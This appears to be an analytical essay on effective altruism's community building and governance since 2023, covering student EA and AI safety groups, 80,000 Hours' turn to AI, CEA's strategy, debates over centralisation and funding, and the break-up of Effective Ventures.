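Jessica McCurdy wrote the second post of 26 June as a companion to Jeyapragasan's. She was CEA's head of groups when the two appeared together at a conference that year (*Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*, 2024). She was unsure which kind of group was better and deliberately gave more space to reasons for staying with EA.

The first reason was personal fit. An excellent EA group might produce more AI safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group, and an organiser who cares about doing good won't necessarily enjoy machine learning. She acknowledged that much of the work, such as collecting email addresses and sending things out on time, needs no knowledge of AI, though a group does need people who can lead discussions. She also compared track records. EA groups had lasted for years, while the successful AI safety groups were about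 a year old and were at top universities, with unusually capable organisers and plenty of money, so other campuses might not be able to copy them.

McCurdy also wanted to keep options open in case another problem became more important. She feared that one kind of group would crowd out the other, as EA groups had once replaced student groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The risks she listed included extra capabilities research and students damaging the field's reputation with professors. In what she called her weakest argument, she wondered whether an undergraduate social club was the right format for AI safety, since senior researchers are more likely to come from doctoral programmes and project managers from professional networks.

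She roughly guessed that in a year or two it would be good for the top 5 to 15 universities for AI to have both kinds of group. The AI safety groups would have paid staff, train people and work with academics. The EA groups would concentrate on comparing causes and would not try to recruit as many people as possible. Elsewhere, CEA would continue to help students start EA groups.

Rob Gledhill, who worked on groups at CEA, had reached a similar position in *Why EA Community building* (2023) two weeks earlier. He cited a 2020 survey of people in EA and longtermism in which 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. He argued that the question of how to do the most good attracts some talented people who would ignore an AI safety group, and vice versa. If all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other could disappear. He also wanted people with EA values among those making decisions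 about AI at critical moments, but not as an overwhelming majority, because they might trust each other too much and dismiss outsiders.

One commenter disliked the impression that EA groups existed to recruit people for AI safety, and asked why anyone would fund EA in general if that were the aim. Gledhill replied that people with no interest in AI could still make the world substantially better, but that groups should say openly that they consider AI safety important. The commenter also thought Gledhill had overlooked how friends with the same values help people who have already changed careers to keep going in workplaces that reward other things.

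The argument for keeping options open depends on EA groups comparing causes. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group wrote that his group had mostly failed to do this. At the end of one introductory course, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither of the last two had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. Students who doubted the AI material tended to leave, so the remaining members increasingly agreed with each other.

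This is one group, and its former president admits he wrote in anger and exaggerated the course for effect. Still, he describes a plausible mechanism, and a commenter added another: a group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. That commenter wanted AI safety to have its own movement so that it would not "end up eating EA". Another commenter objected that people who reach AI safety through EA's principles should not have to leave. An EA group that quietly steers everyone to AI has the weaknesses of both models, because it misses students who would have come for AI and gives the rest little practice in comparing causes.

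### Student groups since 2023

The two kinds of group are now funded separately. Open Philanthropy used to fund both directly, but handed the funding of EA groups to CEA and then, in July 2025, that of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that builds the AI safety field. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025), Kairos offered AI safety organisers mentors and $500 to start a group, with more money once they had a budget. It expected total funding to stay about the same and told EA groups to apply to CEA.

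By autumn 2025, Kairos was supporting 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. But only 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety group in July 2026, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026). The initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who could start groups at universities such as Duke and Johns Hopkins. It thinks groups are rare because a founder must already know about the field, know that help exists and be willing to do a lot of work alone. This fits McCurdy's warning that the early successes depended on exceptional organisers.

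EA groups shrank less than the mood of 2023 suggested they might, and then grew. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported moderate falls in engagement with most of its programmes in 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20–25% in 2025. Its *CEA is growing again* (2026) gives separate counts for university groups in its standard support programme and those in a smaller pilot with closer support. The pilot began with organisers from ten universities, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Oxford, according to *Joris P's quick takes*.

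| University EA groups | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard support: people at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Standard support: graduates of introductory courses | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Standard support: highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |
| Pilot: people at introductory events | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Pilot: graduates of introductory courses | 113 | 235 | +108% |
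| Pilot: highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |

The changes in the table are calculated from the counts. CEA published much higher percentages for the pilot's course graduates and for highly engaged members in both programmes, apparently because it gave the new total as a percentage of the old one. In both programmes attendance grew much faster than the number of people finishing a course, and some of the growth may come from more groups joining. The pilot's results are encouraging, but they start from a very low base, and 36 highly engaged members is a small number across several of the world's best-known universities.

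Jeyapragasan had run Stanford's EA group. The student who moderated his panel with McCurdy had also led it before moving to Stanford's AI safety group. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) lists Stanford EA among the groups that CEA revived in 2025. CEA doesn't explain why the group had lapsed, but the sequence matches what Gledhill feared would happen if good organisers all moved in one direction.

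There is less data on careers. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, more than named any other influence. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative uses this result to argue for new AI safety groups. But the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when far more people came to AI safety through EA, so they are at least as strong an argument for EA groups. Open Philanthropy also funded many of the groups and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, which probably raised the figure.

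*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, reports that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in one academic year, which it calls an outlier. This shows that an AI safety group outside the handful Jeyapragasan described can place people in the field, though some of the 15 might have got there without it. On the EA side, a CEA staff member said in early 2026 that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority, but that he had only just started. None of this evidence covers the later careers of applicants to both kinds of group, which the MIT comparison would require.

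### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

Organisations had to choose without that evidence. During the fortnight, Koehler answered common questions about how 80,000 Hours related to EA. She wrote that the organisation existed to help people have careers with a lot of social impact, and that it could do this even if there were no EA community. Helping the community grow was one part of its strategy. It aimed its website at roughly 100,000 people, about ten times the size of the community, and recommended EA to many of them.

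In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a narrower plan in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that people had only a short time to influence the laws and norms around it. It would keep its old articles online but do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and would put less effort into building the EA community. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons would still fit the plan when it helped the transition to AGI go well.

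80,000 Hours kept the mission Koehler described in 2023, and it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it became less willing to help people who disagreed with that ranking. It gave its view of AI timelines as the reason and did not mention the fortnight. It acknowledged that the change would leave other causes more neglected, and pointed readers to other careers organisations.

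A commenter who found the new direction valuable still wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under a separate name. Over 13 years, the organisation had built trust and search rankings that smaller projects could not quickly replace. The commenter added that if transformative AI was five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics needed to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecasts. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a second website and might still create one, but the main decision was how to use its existing staff and website, which did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

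In *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* (2025), a newcomer called the shift to AI potentially justified but was wary of how little say the community had. Others thought 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as settled. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always had to pursue intermediate goals to do good. That is a fair defence of an organisation specialising, but it is less reassuring for a student who hasn't yet chosen a cause. The career guide does still explain how to compare causes. The bet on short timelines looks better after the forecasts of 2026 than it did when 80,000 Hours made it.

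### CEA stays with principles

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), by contrast, kept its principles-first approach. Its board was open to other strategies while it looked for a new chief executive, but Zach Robinson, who got the job in 2024, committed to the existing one. That August, in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, he wrote that EA is bigger than any one cause and that its value lies in asking how best to help others. He thought specialised field building could also be very valuable, and did not claim that either approach was much better.

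Robinson mainly argued that people working on different causes learn from each other. For example, AI safety campaigners had asked experienced animal advocates how to pressure companies. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining EA. The survey doesn't show whether they had compared causes carefully or drifted towards AI safety in the way that worried Columbia's former president.

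Robinson had resisted a friend's attempts over several years to interest him in AI safety. He changed his mind after taking a job at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on global health and farmed animals and met people who shared his values but ranked causes differently. An AI safety group would miss recruits like him.

The principles-first approach has still given some causes more attention than others. On the main stages of CEA's EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the content covered several causes or none in particular. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risks, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare, so existential risks made up about 43% of all main-stage content. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

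One commenter on Robinson's post found the principles too vague to predict anything CEA would do. Another compared CEA to a centre for medical studies that gets 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology, and thought such a body should not use a name that suggests balance. Robinson had acknowledged that most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team focused on catastrophic risks, and that he would probably feel wrong using it for a conference purely about animal welfare. A defender replied that stating a clear direction was an improvement because it helped people coordinate and gave them something definite to criticise. The objection about money is harder to answer, since a group's budget can favour some causes even if its principles are neutral.

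The one visible link between Robinson's post and the fortnight is a footnote that describes the post as partly a response to calls for EA organisations to have a transparent scope. The EA Forum lists a post from the event with almost the same words in its title. The calls therefore helped prompt CEA to explain its strategy publicly, but nothing in Robinson's account suggests that they determined the strategy itself.

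CEA restated the approach in March 2025, about a week after 80,000 Hours announced its shift towards AI, and again in early 2026. McCurdy now leads CEA's work on growth. For 2026, she and her colleagues aim to increase the number of people at each level of involvement by 10–15%. This is below the 2025 result because they want to spend much of the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

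## Who decides and who pays in EA

80,000 Hours and CEA each set their own strategy, so 80,000 Hours could turn to AI while CEA kept to general principles. In 2023, though, both were legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of UK and US charities, and Open Philanthropy paid for most EA community building. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) described who made decisions under this arrangement and asked whether EA should become more or less centralised. The post drew 154 comments, more than any other on the EA Forum's list for the event.

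### Five kinds of centralisation

MacAskill split centralisation into five dimensions, because a movement can be open in one respect and closed in another.

| Dimension | Question | Where MacAskill placed EA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | Does a small group determine what the whole movement does? | In the middle |
| Ownership | Does anyone legally own the name or other defining features? | Very decentralised |
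| Group membership | Can anyone control who joins or leaves? | Fairly decentralised |
| Information flow | Does information only travel down from decision-makers? | Fairly decentralised |
| Culture | Do people act on their own judgement or defer to others? | In the middle |

Nobody holds a trademark on "effective altruism", so anyone can use those words in a project's name or call themselves part of the movement. People in EA prize independent thinking, but many worry about being a "bad EA" if they disagree with the group, and harsh criticism online adds to the pressure.

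It is harder to say who holds decision-making power. MacAskill distinguishes authority (obeying someone who could punish you), deference (trusting their judgement) and persuasion (accepting their reasons). He rarely saw anyone in EA give orders, but people fairly often chose a field because they trusted better-informed colleagues who thought it important. He also listed several signs that power was concentrated. Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for movement building, and EV housed most of the work. The 17 "senior figures" he named had all worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at EV. CEA ran a forum where about 30 senior people normally met once a year.

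MacAskill wrote that in practice EA works as a "do-ocracy", in which whoever takes on a task decides how to do it. For example, Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was supporting some student groups poorly, so they set up the Global Challenges Project as an alternative, and Open Philanthropy funded it. Founders normally ask many people for feedback first, and are expected to drop a plan if most of those people consider it harmful.

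That custom guards against a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each launch the same harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they launch it only when at least half of them approve, the chance is well below 1%.

In a do-ocracy, a gap usually means nobody has tried to fill it, though newcomers may assume that someone well informed decided not to. Calls for "EA" to do something tend to fail because nobody in particular has to answer them. And when something goes wrong, it may have been nobody's job to prevent it. MacAskill was nervous about writing this because he expected readers to think EA's leaders were disowning responsibility.

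MacAskill explained the misunderstanding with the example of a child drowning in a pond. A passer-by who wades in to help has not become the lifeguard, though onlookers may criticise them as if they had. But he accepted that rescuers take on something close to a lifeguard's duty if they keep other people from helping. This exception matters for CEA because funders have little reason to pay for a second main conference or discussion site while CEA runs the existing ones.

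MacAskill concluded that EA had the "worst of both worlds". Many people thought it was highly centralised, so they blamed the whole movement for one organisation's mistakes or left problems for the "central" groups to solve. Yet EA lacked the tight coordination of an organisation with someone in charge. One commenter replied that being partly centralised also has advantages, because people in EA share information closely and can still start projects without bureaucracy.

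MacAskill's two main reasons for centralising were that a central body could deal better with people who harm the movement, and that it is easier to decentralise later than to centralise later. Against it, he feared that centralisation would lock in the founders' mistakes, and he thought competition produced better organisations. His strongest objection was the practical one that nobody can fire a person from EA. Conference organisers can turn someone away and funders can refuse them grants, but that person can still start a project and call it EA.

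On balance MacAskill favoured somewhat less centralisation, though he was very unsure. His preferred comparison was academic philosophy, where individuals start many of the services that everyone uses. Two philosophers built a job board so good that the American Philosophical Association, which he thought used to run its own, now uses theirs. He wanted people to provide similar services for EA, such as a quarterly journal and an organisation that watches for major risks to the movement.

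### Plant's objection

The philosopher Michael Plant agreed that EA should decentralise but thought MacAskill's own description showed a highly centralised movement. He wrote that, in a movement of perhaps 10,000 people, one organisation supplied most of the money, another controlled the central structures, and all the senior figures came from those two. On a rough ten-point scale of centralisation, he gave EA an 8 and the environmental and feminist movements a 2 or 3. He wrote that a very small group held power in practice, although nobody legally controlled EA.

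One reply was that Plant treated funding as the only decision that mattered. EA's organisations did their own planning, and Open Philanthropy did not threaten to withdraw grants to get its way. But a funder can shape a field without threats, because people design projects they expect it to support.

Plant added that, in his experience, a project without the support of a senior figure struggles to get funding or attention. Ben West, who was on MacAskill's list, thought this was clearly false if taken literally. EA had more than 650 group organisers, and he doubted that many had met the people on the list. He had not met all of them himself. Plant answered that he meant new kinds of project, whereas group organisers repeat an established one.

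West's figure does show that people can do useful work in EA without personal approval from its leaders. Many organisers are volunteers who need no grant. Plant's point is stronger for organisers who want paid staff. Vaidehi Agarwalla, who studied EA's funding for the fortnight, estimated that fewer than ten groups had ever received money from private donors. An organiser of Boston's EA group suggested judging power by how likely someone is to succeed in changing something important, and he thought Open Philanthropy had a tremendous amount by that measure.

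Plant proposed turning CEA into a society whose members pay fees and elect its officers, like the American Philosophical Association. He had applied to join EV's board and said in his application that he wanted to explore this idea. He did not reach the first stage, and EV gave no feedback, which made him doubt that EA's central organisations were open to reform. His rejection is weak evidence that they were not, because EV may have had other reasons, and Plant himself said he was not an obvious choice.

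EA Norway already worked much as he proposed. Its members elect the board and approve the accounts. A former director said that between 2018 and 2021 membership fees roughly covered the annual assembly, while most of the organisation's money came from a CEA grant. The board found private donors to cover the director's salary, mainly to diversify its funding and to plan further ahead than CEA's grant periods allowed. The donations also meant it could afford to return the grant if it disagreed with CEA's conditions. The disagreements never went that far, but an elected board without such donors would have had much less freedom.

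Another commenter argued that elections could increase centralisation by giving CEA a stronger claim to lead. Plant replied that CEA already led in practice and that he mainly wanted to make its position legitimate. He admitted that he had no neat solution to EA's dependence on one large funder.

### Where the money came from

Agarwalla compiled known grants and donations to EA movement building from 2012 to 17 June 2023. After readers and donors pointed out omissions, Agarwalla revised the figures in July, adding private donations and part of the spending of organisations that had helped EA grow while doing other work. For example, Agarwalla counted only part of GiveWell's spending because it mainly evaluates charities.

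| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $245 million | $290 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 66% | 63% |
| FTX Future Fund | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Other donors | 1.5% | 9.6% |

Open Philanthropy's share includes money it passed through the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes smaller grants. The rest came from other funds and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Agarwalla thought the true total was probably between $300 million and $350 million.

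Luke Ding, a long-standing donor, prompted part of the revision. He checked his records and found that he alone had given more than three times the amount listed for all "other donors", and he thought that figure could be more than 15 times too small. The revision raised it from about $4 million to about $28 million. Ding also corrected MacAskill's statement that a project needing $1 million a year probably needed Open Philanthropy. Longview, which advises large donors, had managed without it. Ding later added that an exceptional new project could probably find other backers, but partly at the expense of existing projects.

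MacAskill's estimate of 70% is still about right after these corrections. He had started from Agarwalla's first version and left out the Future Fund, which no longer existed. In the revised data, Open Philanthropy's share without the Future Fund is 63 ÷ (100 − 14.8), or 74%. Its direct grants alone account for 69%.

Agarwalla's yearly figures also show that, apart from relying on Bankman-Fried, EA had made little progress towards finding a second major funder. Open Philanthropy directly supplied 78% of the total in 2018. Its share fell to 47% in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's Future Fund supplied 30%, but returned to 75% in the incomplete data for 2023, after the FTX money was gone.

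For some grants, the same people also held roles at both the funder and the recipient. Nick Beckstead became a trustee of EV's UK charity in 2014 and began leading Open Philanthropy's grants for EA community building in 2016. Claire Zabel took over that work in 2019 and became a trustee the same year. This overlap supports Plant's view that formally separate organisations shared a small group of decision-makers.

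### Giving, clearer scope and the reform project

EA could rely less on one source of money if more people gave. Luke Freeman (2023), then head of Giving What We Can, argued in *We can all help solve funding constraints* that EA had partly caused its own funding shortage. He had joined EA as a donor and welcomed its interest in careers as an addition to giving, a "yes, and", but felt that over time the message became "no, instead". 80,000 Hours began to stress a shortage of talent in 2015, and Giving What We Can merged into CEA in 2016. By 2021, people were talking as if EA had all the money it needed. Freeman wanted members to treat funding as everyone's responsibility, by donating, raising money and introducing projects to people who might support them.

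In *Four claims about the role of effective giving in the EA community*, Hoeijmakers (2023) turned this into more definite norms. Giving at least 10% of one's income to highly effective projects should be normal in EA, but not required. Giving that much should be enough to make someone a full part of the community, whatever their job. And people should be able to give effectively without joining EA. Few commenters disagreed, but giving 10% was far from normal. In a 2020 survey of people in EA, only 20% of those who answered the question had given that much or more the year before.

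Readers argued over whether a typical American in their twenties could afford to give as Hoeijmakers proposed. One pointed out that a salary of about $45,000 puts someone among the world's highest earners. Another calculated that it leaves about $35,000 after tax, less than one estimate of the cost of living in most large American cities. The proposal exempts people who would not have enough left to live comfortably.

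If 10,000 people each gave $5,000 a year, they would raise $50 million, about as much as Agarwalla recorded for all movement building in 2021. But many are students, and much of their money would go to causes such as malaria. Small donors can still have influence beyond the amount they give, because Open Philanthropy tries to limit its share of most organisations' budgets. MacAskill noted that a donation from someone else can therefore lead Open Philanthropy to give more to the same organisation. Freeman and Hoeijmakers both worked for a charity that promotes giving, and neither claimed that small donations would replace a dominant funder.

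In *EA organizations should have a transparent scope*, Joey Savoie (2023) of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship warned that a broad mission can mislead others into thinking an organisation is handling a problem. Other groups then leave the area, and funders move their money elsewhere. He asked organisations to publish their goals for the next year, a budget, how they divide their work between causes, and anything they do or don't do that might surprise outsiders.

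In the comments, Savoie gave 80,000 Hours as an example of useful disclosure. It had published figures suggesting that only about 20% of its effort went to areas other than existential risk and building EA, which surprised a reader who had been sending people interested in public health there. Another commenter thought CEA's website already explained its scope well enough. Savoie disagreed, partly because he couldn't find a recent budget. CEA later published one for 2023, a small but traceable result that took far less work than reorganising anything.

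Julia Wise, of CEA's community health team, was leading a broader review with Ozzie Gooen, who ran a research institute, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. Wise (2023) explained in *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* that the group was collecting ideas and would make non-binding recommendations. A commenter questioned whether Wise could review EA's institutions impartially when her own team faced criticism over its handling of sexual misconduct. Wise agreed that she should not evaluate her team and said that separate investigations were under way. The group also stopped calling itself a "task force" because the name made it sound more official than it was.

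The project ended that November after about two person-months of work. Wise (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, reported few clear wins, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or do harm. A wider range of funders looked more clearly beneficial but was hard to achieve. Wise, Gooen and Donald also published a list of possible projects and left most of them for others to take up. Among other things, they wanted someone to fully investigate EA's links with FTX. The project produced advice and ideas but had no power to make anyone use them, which fits MacAskill's account of a do-ocracy.

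### The break-up of Effective Ventures

MacAskill had expected about half of EV's projects to become independent within a year or two, but in December 2023 Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that all of them would leave, probably within one to two years. EV had just settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate for $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. An outside law firm had found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud.

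Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, explained how EV had outgrown its management. By November 2022 it housed 11 projects and three independent researchers, but neither of its two charities had a chief executive, and its only in-house lawyer had started in July. Volunteer trustees divided their time between largely unrelated projects, and EV had no policy for cases where one project's risks threatened the rest.

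Several projects had left EV by October 2024, including Giving What We Can. A commenter on Robinson's post credited EV's team with helping it start out with sound governance. 80,000 Hours had announced its departure in December 2023 and CEA in January 2024, but CEA was still part of EV in October 2024. According to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK*, the British charity expected in its accounts to wind down in 2025 or later.

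By October 2024, MacAskill had also left the British board, as he had promised in his post, and every trustee who had served when FTX collapsed had left one or the other of the two boards. Robinson's reasons for the turnover included burnout, disagreements and some trustees being unable to take part in decisions about FTX.

The break-up went in the direction MacAskill wanted, but there is no sign that his post caused it. EV's projects were already considering independence when he wrote, and Robinson attributed the decision to drawbacks of centralisation that the FTX crisis had exposed. The break-up also addressed only part of Plant's complaint, because separate boards protect projects from each other's scandals and lawsuits but do not give members a vote or bring in a new funder.

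MacAskill tentatively suggested renaming CEA, because "Centre for Effective Altruism" implies control over the movement, and the EA Forum, so that outsiders would not mistake its posts for official views. He half-seriously proposed "MoreGood" for the Forum. Both still had their old names in 2026.

### New money after 2023

EA has more money than it did after FTX collapsed. In a 2026 podcast interview, MacAskill said funding had grown by 50% to nearly $2 billion a year, according to Shortform's *EA, AI, and the End of Work*. That total covers much more than the movement building Agarwalla measured and doesn't show how many donors contributed. CEA, at least, still got most of its money from Open Philanthropy in August 2024.

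Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has handed decisions about group funding to CEA and Kairos, though the money still comes from the same source. This resembles the regranting that MacAskill recommended, in which a large donor lets other people choose where its money goes. Student organisers now deal with a different grantmaker, but CEA and Kairos can both still lose their budgets if that one funder changes its mind.

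Donations from staff at AI companies could change this more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the obvious example because several of its founders and early employees had ties to EA and their shares have become very valuable. If hundreds of employees donated separately, no single grantmaker could decide which projects survived.

Their donations would still depend on the same share price. Suppose 100 employees each give $1 million a year from their shares. If the price halves and they cut their giving in proportion, the total falls from $100 million to $50 million, just as it would with one donor. The employees would also have a financial interest in a company whose work many AI safety projects need to judge.
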